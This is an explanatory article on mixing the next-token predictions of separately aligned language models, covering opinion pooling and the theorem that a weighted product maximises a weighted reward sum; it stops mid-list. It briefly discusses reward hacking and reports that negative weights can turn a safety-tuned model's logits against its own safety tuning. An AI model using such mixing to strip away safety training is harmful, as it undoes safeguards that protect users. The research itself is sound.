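# Combining the next-token predictions of separately aligned language models to serve several objectives

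## What does it mean to mix the outputs of several aligned models?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. After initial training, developers usually tune the model further to bring its responses closer to what people want, a process called alignment. Most tuning methods optimize a single score, but people want several things from a response at once and disagree about how much each should count. One solution is to tune several copies of the same model, each for one objective, and combine their predictions at every step. Whoever runs the models can then change the weight of each objective for each user or response without retraining.

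In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) called their version of this approach multi-objective decoding (MOD). Decoding means turning a model's predictions into text. *Merge and Guide* (2025) proposes a different method for the same problem and describes MOD as the most closely related earlier work.

### A 70/30 request

A developer might have two such copies. The first does well on helpfulness and gives full answers to almost any question. The second does well on harmlessness and declines or hedges when a request looks risky. A user who teaches a course for locksmiths wants a mix of, say, 70 per cent helpfulness and 30 per cent harmlessness. The numbers 0.7 and 0.3 are the preference weights. Each objective has one weight, and the weights are normally non-negative and add up to one.

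Shi and colleagues built almost exactly this setup. They started from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They then tuned three models from the result, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

In this literature, the user's weights apply to scores. A user who gives helpfulness a weight of 70 per cent and harmlessness 30 per cent wants responses for which 0.7 times the helpfulness score plus 0.3 times the harmlessness score is high. The mixing method instead applies these weights to the models' predictions. Much of the theory concerns whether, and when, that substitution is legitimate.

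### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit multiplies each result and the total by the same factor.

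The software that runs the model then picks a token. It can sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, or choose greedily, taking the most probable one. It appends the token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until it picks a special end token.

Each prediction takes all the earlier tokens into account, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities. Write x for the prompt, y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the response y, and π for the model. Then

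π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a response is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a three-token response with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. A 200-token response with a probability of 0.8 for each token has a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which is why programs add logarithms instead of multiplying. Models generate responses one token at a time, but the tuning described next is usually based on judgments of whole responses.

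### What tuning aims at

Tuning adjusts a model to increase a reward, a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a complete response y and returns one number. Sometimes a programmer can write this function directly. More often it comes from a reward model, a network that developers train on human comparisons in which annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which annotators prefer the first response with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is its reward minus the other's. Annotators would therefore prefer a response with a one-point lead about 73 per cent of the time, and one with a two-point lead about 88 per cent.

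Maximising a reward tends to damage the model, because a reward captures only part of what people care about. For example, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, tuned a summarising model with a reward of 0 for summaries with a length between 40 and 50 and −1 for all others. A model can earn the maximum reward by copying the source text and cutting it off at the right length. As they loosened the constraint on tuning, the rewards rose and the summaries got worse.

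The restraint in question is a tie to the reference model, the starting model from which developers tune the others. It is usually a model that has already learned from examples of good responses. The standard objective is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(tuned model || reference model)

where the expectation averages over prompts and over the responses that the tuned model generates.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions P and Q, KL(P || Q) is the sum of P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all outcomes y. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes the value. For example, if the tuned model gives a response a probability of 50 per cent and the reference model gives it 1 per cent, that response adds 0.5 × ln 50, about 1.96, to the sum when the tuned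 model is P, but about −0.04 when the reference model is P. The objective above puts the tuned model first, which is called a reverse KL penalty. It penalizes the tuned model heavily for favouring responses that the reference model would rarely give, and much more lightly for no longer giving responses that the reference model gave.

The strength β sets how heavily divergence from the reference model is penalised relative to reward. A large β keeps the tuned model so close to the reference model that tuning achieves little, while a small β lets it drift towards whatever the reward overvalues, a problem known as reward hacking. No formula gives the right value in advance, and Liu and colleagues describe the usual practice as trial and error, with a new training run for each candidate β.

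Most of the models in this literature were trained with one of two methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has the model generate responses, scores each one by its reward minus the KL term, and raises the probability of those that scored higher than expected. It limits how much any one update can gain by changing those probabilities, so that a single batch does not change the model much.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, measuring both against the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived this rule from the same KL-penalised objective.

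Both methods are still in use. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls DPO a standard alternative for open-weight models, which are the ones whose logits outsiders can read and mix, because anyone can download their parameters. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with a new edition in September 2026, reports that most tuning on human preferences still uses a KL penalty. However, many developers of reasoning models dropped it for their long training runs on problems with checkable answers. This is a problem for mixing, because the theoretical case for it relies on the penalty.

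### Adding logits, multiplying probabilities

In this simplified example, the helpful model and the harmless model both receive the question "How do I open a lock without the key?" and share a vocabulary of only three tokens. This table shows invented logits and the probabilities computed from them.

| First token | Helpful model: logit | Helpful model: probability | Harmless model: logit | Harmless model: probability | 70/30 mix: logit | 70/30 mix: probability |
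|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 3 | 0.705 | 0 | 0.035 | 2.1 | 0.453 |
| Well | 2 | 0.259 | 2 | 0.259 | 2.0 | 0.410 |
| Sorry | 0 | 0.035 | 3 | 0.705 | 0.9 | 0.137 |

The mixed logit for "Sure" is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1. The other two are calculated the same way, and softmax converts the three mixed logits into the probabilities in the last column.

Multiplication gives the same probabilities. Each model's probability is raised to the power of its weight, and the results are multiplied. For "Sure" this gives 0.705^0.7 × 0.035^0.3, or about 0.287. "Well" comes to 0.259 and "Sorry" to 0.086. These add up to about 0.63, so dividing each by the total gives 0.453, 0.410 and 0.137 again.

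The agreement holds for any numbers because the logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. A weighted sum of logits is therefore a weighted sum of log-probabilities plus a constant. Taking exponentials turns that sum into a product of powers of the probabilities, and dividing by the total removes the constant, which leaves a geometric mixture of the models' next-token distributions. Liu and colleagues prove this for one aligned model and its reference model and note that it extends to several. Shi and colleagues decode greedily from this mixture in their main experiments, choosing the token with the highest weighted product at each step.

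The chosen token depends on the weights. At 70/30, a greedy rule picks "Sure". It picks "Well", which neither model ranks first, when the helpful model's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, and "Sorry" when that weight is below one-third.

Something similar happens with real models. Liu and colleagues blended Zephyr-7B, an open chat model tuned with DPO, with its own reference model, and asked how to make a fake credit card:

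- With a weight of 0 on the tuned model, the reply listed the steps.
- At one-sixth, it opened by condemning crime and then offered a general overview all the same.
- At 1, it warned the user off.
- At 10, which puts a weight of −9 on the reference model, the warning began to break down into run-together words.

One hand-picked prompt is weak evidence, but the reply at a weight of one-sixth does combine features of each model within the same few sentences. The reply at a weight of 10 suggests that the weights cannot be set to arbitrary values.

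### Other routes to the same balance

A developer can also reach a 70/30 balance by adding the rewards together with those weights and tuning a new model for each balance requested. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes combining rewards this way as the typical approach. Parameter merging averages the parameters of the single-objective models to produce one network, which takes only as much compute to run as a single model. Conditioning trains one model that takes the reward weights as part of its input, so the user states the balance along with the prompt.

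*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) weights helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness during generation, but it uses one frozen model and scores that model's candidate continuations with external reward models. Several large developers now train specialist models and then teach one final model to imitate them all. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4, both Chinese open-weight models. The developers do this to gather many skills in one model, and the user has no weights to set afterwards.

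Mixing avoids training a new model for each balance of objectives. Three objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 allow 66 different balances. Retraining would take 66 models, while mixing takes only three, though it has to run all three for every token.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

The identity between adding logits and multiplying probabilities holds for any models that share a vocabulary, however they were trained, but it does not show that a 70/30 mix of predictions earns the best 70/30 total of helpfulness and harmlessness. It also does not define "best" when a KL penalty counts against that total. A theorem settles both points for whole responses, provided that each model is the exact optimum for its own reward and that all the models share one reference model and one β. Real systems mix token by token, however, and no training run reaches the exact optimum. This leaves open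 whether the mix used in practice is still optimal, for which objective, and when it fails.

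## Why multiply probabilities instead of averaging them?

Mixing logits multiplies the models' probabilities, but a developer could also average them, which looks simpler and perhaps more natural. Statisticians faced this choice long before language models existed, when they wanted to combine several experts' probabilities into one set. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) critiques the early work on this problem and includes an annotated bibliography.

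### Two kinds of pool

Call the experts' distributions Q₁ to Q_M and give them weights w₁ to w_M that add up to one. The linear opinion pool is their weighted average, or arithmetic mixture:

P(y) = w₁Q₁(y) + … + w_M Q_M(y)

The logarithmic opinion pool is the geometric mixture that adding logits produces, with Z for the total that normalises it:

P(y) = Q₁(y)^w₁ × … × Q_M(y)^w_M / Z

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the linear pool to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace. Sources differ on who to credit for the logarithmic pool. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, credit Bacharach, while *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) follows Genest and Zidek in naming Peter Hammond. Machine learning researchers usually call the logarithmic pool a product of experts, a name that comes from Hinton's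 1999 work. His original version gives every expert an exponent of one.

This table applies both pools to the two models from the lock-opening example, with 70 per cent of the weight on the helpful one.

| First token | Helpful model | Harmless model | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.705 | 0.035 | 0.504 | 0.453 |
| Well | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0.410 |
| Sorry | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.236 | 0.137 |

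The row for "Well" shows the main difference. Both models give it 0.259, so the average does too, but the product raises it to 0.410 because neither model gives it a low probability. Unlike an average, a product can be higher or lower than every member's probability.

Sampling from the average of two models' probabilities for whole responses is the same as choosing one model at random to write each response. A user who asked for 70 per cent helpfulness would get the helpful model's response seven times in ten and the harmless model's response otherwise, and no response would have to be both helpful and harmless. Multiplying the probabilities favours responses to which both models assign reasonably high probability.

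Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, made the same point about images of faces. It takes about 35 numbers to describe a face's shape, pose, expression and lighting. If each model constrains only some of them, an average stays as vague as the individual models, while the product can constrain all 35. He also imagined a sentence model with one expert for tense and another for agreement between subject and verb. He noted that samples from a product are hard to generate because the normalizing constant, Z, sums over every possible outcome. This sum is easy to compute for a single token, since the vocabulary is finite, but not for whole responses.

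### Two axioms, one each

Statisticians have often compared pooling rules by listing properties a good rule should have. Averaging and multiplying differ on two of these properties.

A rule is externally Bayesian if it does not matter whether the experts learn a piece of evidence before or after someone pools their opinions. Madansky proposed this requirement in 1964. To update on evidence, each expert multiplies the probability of every outcome by a likelihood L(y), which says how well the outcome fits the evidence, and then renormalises. If the experts do this first, the weighted product becomes

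(Q₁L)^w₁ × … × (Q_M L)^w_M = Q₁^w₁ × … × Q_M^w_M × L^(w₁ + … + w_M)

Pooling first and updating afterwards gives the same product times L. The two orders agree for every L only if the weights add up to one. With two experts and an exponent of one for each, updating first squares L, so the pool counts the same evidence twice. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) acknowledges this failure in its own rule, a plain product.

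The second property concerns groups of outcomes. A group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, and statisticians call this summing marginalisation. A pooling rule commutes with marginalisation if merging outcomes into groups and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling and then merging. Averaging always does, because a sum of averages equals the average of the sums. Multiplying generally does not, because it involves raising probabilities to powers, and a power of a sum generally differs from the sum of the powers.

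We can test both properties on the lock-opening models. For the first test, suppose the user shows a locksmith's licence, evidence that is five times less likely if "Sorry" is the right way to open the reply than if "Sure" or "Well" is. For the second, suppose we merge "Sure" and "Well" into one outcome, "no apology". The resulting probabilities of "Sorry" are as follows.

| Order of steps | Average | Product |
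|---|---|---|
| Update, then pool | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| Pool, then update | 0.058 | 0.031 |
| Merge, then pool | 0.236 | 0.113 |
| Pool, then merge | 0.236 | 0.137 |

Each rule passes one test and fails the other, and theorems from the 1980s show that this is not specific to the example. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule. McConway showed in 1981 that only linear pools commute with marginalisation, given at least three outcomes and a rule that keeps any opinion all the experts share. The only linear pools that are also externally Bayesian put all the weight on one expert, which defeats the purpose of pooling. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* concludes that such properties might not be the deciding factor in choosing between the two rules.

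Both properties matter in practice for language models. Developers sometimes add a fixed amount to a token's logit to make it more or less common. With a weighted product, they get the same result whether they do this once to the mixture or to every model beforehand. The failure on marginalisation is more serious. A model's probability for the next token is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that could continue from it, so pooling next-token distributions can give a different result from pooling distributions over whole responses.

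External Bayesianity is also a weaker argument for a rule than it sounds. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes the full class of rules that have this property, and Faria and Smith point out that the weights in this class may be negative as long as they add up to one. The mixture with weights of 10 and −9 was therefore externally Bayesian, even though it made Liu and colleagues' model run its words together.

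### Do the models hold opinions at all?

Dietrich and List defend external Bayesianity only for experts who share all their information and interpret it differently. They argue that if each expert has private evidence, agreement should make the group more confident than any member. Two experts who start from even odds and separately reach 0.9 should together reach about 0.99. A plain product gives this result, but a weighted one does not. However, *Support for Geometric Pooling* shows that under certain assumptions, the geometric pool matches full Bayesian updating even for agents with a common prior and private information.

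Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, go through the possibilities for two reports of 0.3 and 0.8 on a yes/no question:

- The average, 0.55, is correct if one of the two reports applies and nobody knows which.
- The geometric pool, 0.57, is correct if, for example, both reports repeat the same evidence.
- The plain product, 0.63, is correct if the evidence is independent and both experts started from even odds.

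All three give the same yes/no decision at a threshold of one half, so a test that only counts correct decisions could not distinguish them.

Models tuned from the same reference model are far from independent. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) covers a related case, where researchers ask one language model for several probability estimates and multiply them with exponents of one. If the estimates share an error, each one added makes the combined distribution put more probability on a wrong answer. This risk is a good reason to keep the weights summing to one.

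The helpful and harmless models differ because they were tuned for different rewards, not because they have different evidence about a fact. Tuning raised the harmless model's probability for "Sorry" to 0.705 because apologies earned reward. Arguments about evidence therefore support multiplying the probabilities less firmly here than they would for weather forecasters, and the stronger case has to come from the rewards.

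### The veto

Suppose two models have equal weight, and one gives a token a probability of 0.0001 while the other gives it 0.5. The average is about 0.25. The geometric mean is √(0.0001 × 0.5), or about 0.007 before normalisation. If both models put the rest of their probability on the same other token, normalising raises this only to about 0.01, so the first model's low probability in effect rules the token out. A probability of exactly zero would rule it out completely, whatever the other model gave it, but the softmax function never produces an exact zero.

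This is useful when the token would begin dangerous instructions and the low number comes from a model tuned for harmlessness. An average would pick the token a quarter of the time. But it is equally harmful when the low number comes from a gap in the model's training. A harmlessness model trained on little chemistry might give 0.0001 to the correct name of a compound, and the product would then suppress the right answer, even if the other model gave it a very high probability.

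The product is also very sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If the first model's probability falls from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, the average hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to a hundredth of its value. Heskes (1998), in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, considers the veto a drawback only if the experts' distributions are not carefully estimated. That is less reassuring for language models, which spread a little probability over tens of thousands of tokens they have rarely or never seen in a given context.

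Lowering the vetoing model's weight weakens the veto. In the example, the unnormalised product rises from 0.007 to 0.039 when that model's weight is 0.3, and to 0.21 when it is 0.1.

A low probability from the helpful model can veto a token just as one from the safety model can. In the lock-opening example, the helpful model gives "Sorry" a probability of only 0.035, so multiplication produces "Sorry" 14 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for averaging. A developer who chooses multiplication because it sounds cautious may therefore get fewer refusals than with averaging.

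### The closest distribution to all the models

Another way to choose a pool is to ask which single distribution P lies closest to all the models at once. With KL divergence as the measure, the answer depends on the direction. Take first the weighted sum of the divergences from P to each model:

w₁ KL(P || Q₁) + … + w_M KL(P || Q_M)

Each term is a sum over outcomes of P(y) × (log P(y) − log Qᵢ(y)). Because the weights add up to one, the whole expression equals the sum over y of

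P(y) × (log P(y) − log(Q₁(y)^w₁ × … × Q_M(y)^w_M))

The product inside the last logarithm is Z times G, where G is the logarithmic pool, so the expression equals KL(P || G) − log Z. Z does not depend on P, so the minimum is at P = G, where the divergence is zero and the sum equals −log Z. In the lock-opening example, Z is 0.63, so the minimum is about 0.46, compared with 0.52 for the average.

If the order is swapped, so that the sum contains KL(Qᵢ || P), the average minimizes the sum. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives both results. Papers name the two directions inconsistently, so comparing them requires checking the formulas. The 2025 paper calls KL(P || Qᵢ) the forward direction, while *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) calls it reverse.

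KL(P || Qᵢ) puts P first, as the penalty used in tuning does, so it mainly penalises P for favouring what model i would rarely produce. This penalty is the source of the veto. The shared form is an early sign that products suit models trained with the tuning penalty. KL(Qᵢ || P) instead becomes large when P neglects something that model i often produces, so P has to cover everything the models often produce.

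Heskes used the same algebra to show that, if there is a true distribution T, KL(T || G) equals the weighted average of the experts' divergences from T, plus log Z. Since log Z is never positive, the pool's error is never larger than the experts' average error. For a given average error, the pool's error is smaller the more the experts disagree. In the lock-opening example, it would be 0.46 below the average. The linear pool also never does worse than the experts' average, though the formula for its gain is more complicated. Neither result guarantees that a pool will beat the best expert.

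### From minimum to maximum

The average and the product belong to one family. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, combine models with generalised means, which have a single adjustable number τ:

P(y) = (w₁Q₁(y)^τ + … + w_M Q_M(y)^τ)^(1/τ) / Z

Setting τ to 1 gives the average, and letting it approach 0 gives the weighted product. The result approaches the smallest of the models' probabilities as τ goes to minus infinity, and the largest as τ goes to plus infinity. The table shows the unnormalised result for probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.5 with equal weights.

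| τ | Name | Result for 0.0001 and 0.5 | Divergence minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.0001 | largest value of log(P/Qᵢ) |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.0002 | χ², with P first |
| 0 | Product | 0.007 | KL(P &#124;&#124; Qᵢ) |
| 1 | Average | 0.25 | KL(Qᵢ &#124;&#124; P) |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 0.35 | χ², with Qᵢ first |
| +∞ | Maximum | 0.5 | largest value of log(Qᵢ/P) |

The χ² divergence sums the squared differences between two distributions, each divided by the second distribution's probability. For the minimum and the maximum, P minimises the largest divergence from any model instead of a weighted sum of the divergences.

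The last column follows from a theorem about α-divergences, a family that contains both directions of KL as limits. For α other than 0 and 1,

D_α(P || Q) = (1 − Σ P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α))

Chan and colleagues minimise the weighted sum of these divergences while requiring P to sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero shows that P(y)^(α−1) × Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(y)^(1−α) must have the same value for every y. Solving for P gives the generalised mean with τ = 1 − α. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) proved the corresponding result for continuous quantities in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, before the mathematics was applied to language models.

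When τ is zero or below, an outcome has zero probability in the mix if any one model gives it zero probability. When τ is above zero, this happens only if every model does. A developer who finds it too strict that one model can exclude an outcome from the product could therefore choose a τ between 0 and 1, although the mix would no longer be a weighted sum of logits.

### An average cannot beat its best member

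Chan and colleagues also prove that a weighted average of models cannot have a higher expected accuracy than the best model in it, where expected accuracy is the probability that a sampled response is correct. This is because the average's expected accuracy equals the weighted average of the models' expected accuracies. Two equally weighted models with accuracies of 60 and 80 per cent therefore give exactly 70 per cent, and no choice of weights gives more than 80.

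The proof relies only on the linearity of expectation, so it also holds for a reward in place of correctness. Suppose a user wants to maximize a score weighted 70% toward helpfulness and 30% toward harmlessness. If we ignore the KL penalty, averaging the two models' probabilities over whole responses never gives a higher expected score than using the better model alone. This is a serious objection to averaging as a way to balance objectives.

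The bound covers only averages of whole responses or of one-token answers. Chan and colleagues also use it to explain the weak results of methods that average token by token, but those methods produce a different distribution over responses, so the proof does not strictly apply to them. The bound also assumes sampling, and averaging can still help with greedy decoding, which Shi and colleagues used in their main experiments. Suppose model A gives the correct answer a probability of 90 per cent on one question and 40 per cent on another, and model B does the reverse. If each question has only one wrong answer, each model's top choice is right on only one question. The average gives the correct answer 65 per cent on both questions, so its top choice is right on both.

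Unlike an average, a product can give the correct answer a higher probability than either model does. Suppose two models each give the correct answer 40 per cent. The first gives one wrong answer 55 per cent and another 5 per cent, and the second reverses those two figures. The average for the correct answer stays at 40 per cent, but an equally weighted product reaches 55 per cent because each wrong answer has a low probability under one of the models. Chan and colleagues found the same tendency in most of their experiments. However, a product can also fall well below the average when one model gives the correct answer a very low probability. If one model gives it 80 per cent and the other 1 per cent, with a single wrong answer taking the rest, the average is about 40 per cent and the product only 17 per cent.

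## Why does a weighted product maximise a weighted sum of rewards?

The reason to multiply models' probabilities instead of averaging them comes from how developers tune the models, since accuracy alone gives no general reason to do so. A model that maximises its own reward minus a reverse KL penalty encodes that reward in its log-probabilities. Multiplying such models' probabilities adds their log-probabilities, and therefore adds their rewards. The proof finds the best model for one reward, recovers the reward from that model, and uses rewards recovered this way to build the best model for their weighted sum.

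### The best model for one reward

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. The tuned model π should maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all complete responses y and π_ref is the reference model. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not add up to one. Call its total Z, and divide by Z to get a proper distribution:

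π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β log Z − β KL(π || π_opt). Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the unique optimum. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, setting the derivative of the objective to zero while requiring the probabilities to sum to one.

The best model multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and renormalises. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling both leaves the model unchanged.

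In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the tuned model is the posterior. The single-objective models are then posteriors with the same prior but different rewards as evidence.

### Recovering the reward from the model

Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging it gives

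r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so anyone who has both the tuned model and the reference model can work out each response's reward, up to a constant, without the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this inversion. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to score responses when training models to pass several automatic checks at once.

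Conversely, Yamashita and colleagues point out that a model π tuned by any method is the exact optimum for the reward β log(π/π_ref). Even a badly trained model is therefore optimal for some reward, though perhaps not the one its developer intended.

The inversion depends on the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that without one, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. For a single model this mainly costs variety. For mixing it is fatal, as an example from Shi and colleagues shows. It has four possible responses and two equally weighted rewards:

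- The first response scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second.
- The second response scores −1 and 1.
- Of the other two, one scores ½ on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both.

Without a KL penalty, one model always gives the first response and the other always gives the second. The best compromise is the response that scores ½ on both rewards, but the models' outputs don't depend on which of the remaining responses that is, so no rule that uses only the models can find it. A KL penalty solves this because each model then keeps some probability on every response, in proportions that depend on the rewards.

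### Adding the rewards together

Suppose now that a user wants the weighted reward w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M, with the same β. The best model for it, π_w, follows from the formula for one reward:

π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + w_M r_M(y))/β)

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every response". The inversion shows that exp(rᵢ/β) is πᵢ/π_ref times such a factor, where πᵢ is the model tuned on reward i. Substituting this for each reward gives

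π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π₁(y)/π_ref(y))^w₁ × … × (π_M(y)/π_ref(y))^w_M

The reference model appears once at the front and again in every denominator, so its total exponent is 1 − (w₁ + … + w_M). If the weights add up to one, this exponent is zero and the reference model cancels:

π_w(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ × … × π_M(y)^w_M

This is the geometric mixture. Its weights are the same as the user's weights on the rewards, which justifies weighting the models' predictions 70/30 when the user weights their rewards 70/30.

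### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1. C scores highest on the first reward, A scores highest on the second, and B scores fairly well on both. The user weights the two rewards equally.

| Response | Reference | exp(r₁) | exp(r₂) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Best for both | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 0.143 | 0.763 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.453 |
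| B | 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 0.343 | 0.203 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.273 |
| C | 0.2 | 9 | 1 | 0.514 | 0.034 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.274 |

For model 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(r₁) gives 0.5, 1.2 and 1.8. Dividing each by their sum, 3.5, gives the probabilities in the table. The calculation for model 2 is the same, with a sum of 5.9.

The "Best for both" column is calculated directly from the rewards. The exponential of the average reward is the square root of exp(r₁) × exp(r₂), which is 3 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 1.5, 1.2 and 0.6, and dividing by their total of 3.3 gives 0.455, 0.364 and 0.182.

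The "Product" column uses only the two tuned models. For A, the square root of 0.143 × 0.763 is 0.330, and the figures for B and C are 0.264 and 0.132. Dividing each by their total, 0.726, gives the same three probabilities as before. The average is almost right for A, but it shifts nine percentage points from B, the compromise, to C, which does well on only one reward.

### What "optimal" means here

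According to the theorem, the product maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty, so it does not necessarily earn the highest reward. The next table compares four ways of responding in the same example.

| Way of responding | Expected weighted reward | KL penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.185 | 0 | 1.185 |
| Product | 1.203 | 0.009 | 1.194 |
| Average | 1.177 | 0.016 | 1.161 |
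| Always B | 1.386 | 1.204 | 0.182 |

Always answering B earns the most reward by a wide margin, but it departs so far from the reference model that the penalty cancels nearly all of that reward. The average does worse than the unchanged reference model. The product beats the reference model by only 0.009, because the two rewards conflict and their weighted sum hardly differs between responses. A developer who cares more about raw reward than about staying close to the reference model should lower β rather than change how the models are mixed.

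The theorem also doesn't show that users want a weighted sum. Yamashita and colleagues object that such a sum fixes in advance how much of a loss on one requirement a gain on another can offset. In one of their experiments, a small model filled in the blanks of a program that should print "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Each number from 1 to 60 was a separate check. They trained one version on the share of checks passed, which is an equally weighted sum of 60 rewards. After 153,600 sampled programs, this version passed 98 per cent of the checks on average but had only a 0.03 per cent chance of handling 33 correctly, the one number in the range that is a multiple of both. A version trained on comparisons between programs, without adding up the checks, handled 33 correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. Neither version involved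 mixing, but a mixture that maximises a weighted sum has the same weakness, because it can fail one objective completely and still score well.

The theorem also concerns sampling from the product, not greedy decoding. Shi and colleagues note that their greedy method gives no distribution to sample from, so they could not measure its KL divergence from the reference model. They offer example responses as evidence that it stays close. They prove separately that, for some threshold, the response with the highest product is the most probable under the reference model among all responses whose weighted reward reaches that threshold.

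This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the proof sets the threshold to the chosen response's own reward. It therefore rules out a response only if another has a higher reference probability and at least as high a reward. In the example, it rules out only C, because A has the same weighted reward and a higher reference probability. It doesn't rule out B, even though the product's top choice is A.

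### Other weights and unequal penalties

The derivation never uses the fact that the weights add up to one until the last step, and it does not require the models to share one β. If model i was trained with strength βᵢ, its reward is βᵢ log(πᵢ/π_ref) plus a constant. For a target strength β, the same substitution gives the general form:

π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π₁(y)/π_ref(y))^(w₁β₁/β) × … × (π_M(y)/π_ref(y))^(w_Mβ_M/β)

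The reference model cancels when these new exponents add up to one, which they always do if the target is w₁β₁ + … + w_Mβ_M. With equal weights, strengths of 1 and 0.5, and a target of 1, the exponents are 0.5 and 0.25, so the reference model has an exponent of 0.25. Unequal strengths therefore change which exponents a developer should use for a given preference.

Liu and colleagues derive the version with a shared β and weights that can have any sum in an appendix. Their result shows why a plain product with exponents of one, like Hinton's, is the wrong formula for the full sum of rewards. In the three-response example, a user who wants r₁ + r₂ instead of half of each should get probabilities of 0.405, 0.432 and 0.162, which make B the most probable response. Multiplying the two models without dividing by the reference model gives 0.556, 0.356 and 0.089. This counts the reference model twice,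 so A becomes the most probable response because the reference model favours it.

With only one tuned model and a weight of λ, the general form becomes

π_ref(y)^(1 − λ) × π₁(y)^λ / Z

This is the best model for the same reward with a penalty of β/λ, so changing λ after training strengthens or weakens the model's alignment. In the example, setting λ to ½ for model 1 doubles the penalty and gives probabilities of 0.294, 0.353 and 0.353. Setting it to 2 halves the penalty and gives 0.023, 0.223 and 0.753. Liu and colleagues generated their replies about a fake credit card by applying this formula token by token. A weight of 10 corresponds to a tenth of the original penalty, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting model writes well.

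The algebra also holds for negative weights, which reward the opposite of what a model was tuned for. Shi and colleagues tried this with one model tuned for response quality and another for safety. As they moved the weights from (1, 0) to (5, −4), the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, while the helpfulness score ended close to where it started. Anyone who can read the logits of a safety-tuned model and a second model can therefore use the safety tuning to make the mixture less safe.

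### What the proof assumes

The result is exact, but only under these conditions:

- All the models share one reference model. Otherwise the references do not cancel, and the product is optimal for a penalty that ties it to a geometric mixture of the references instead.
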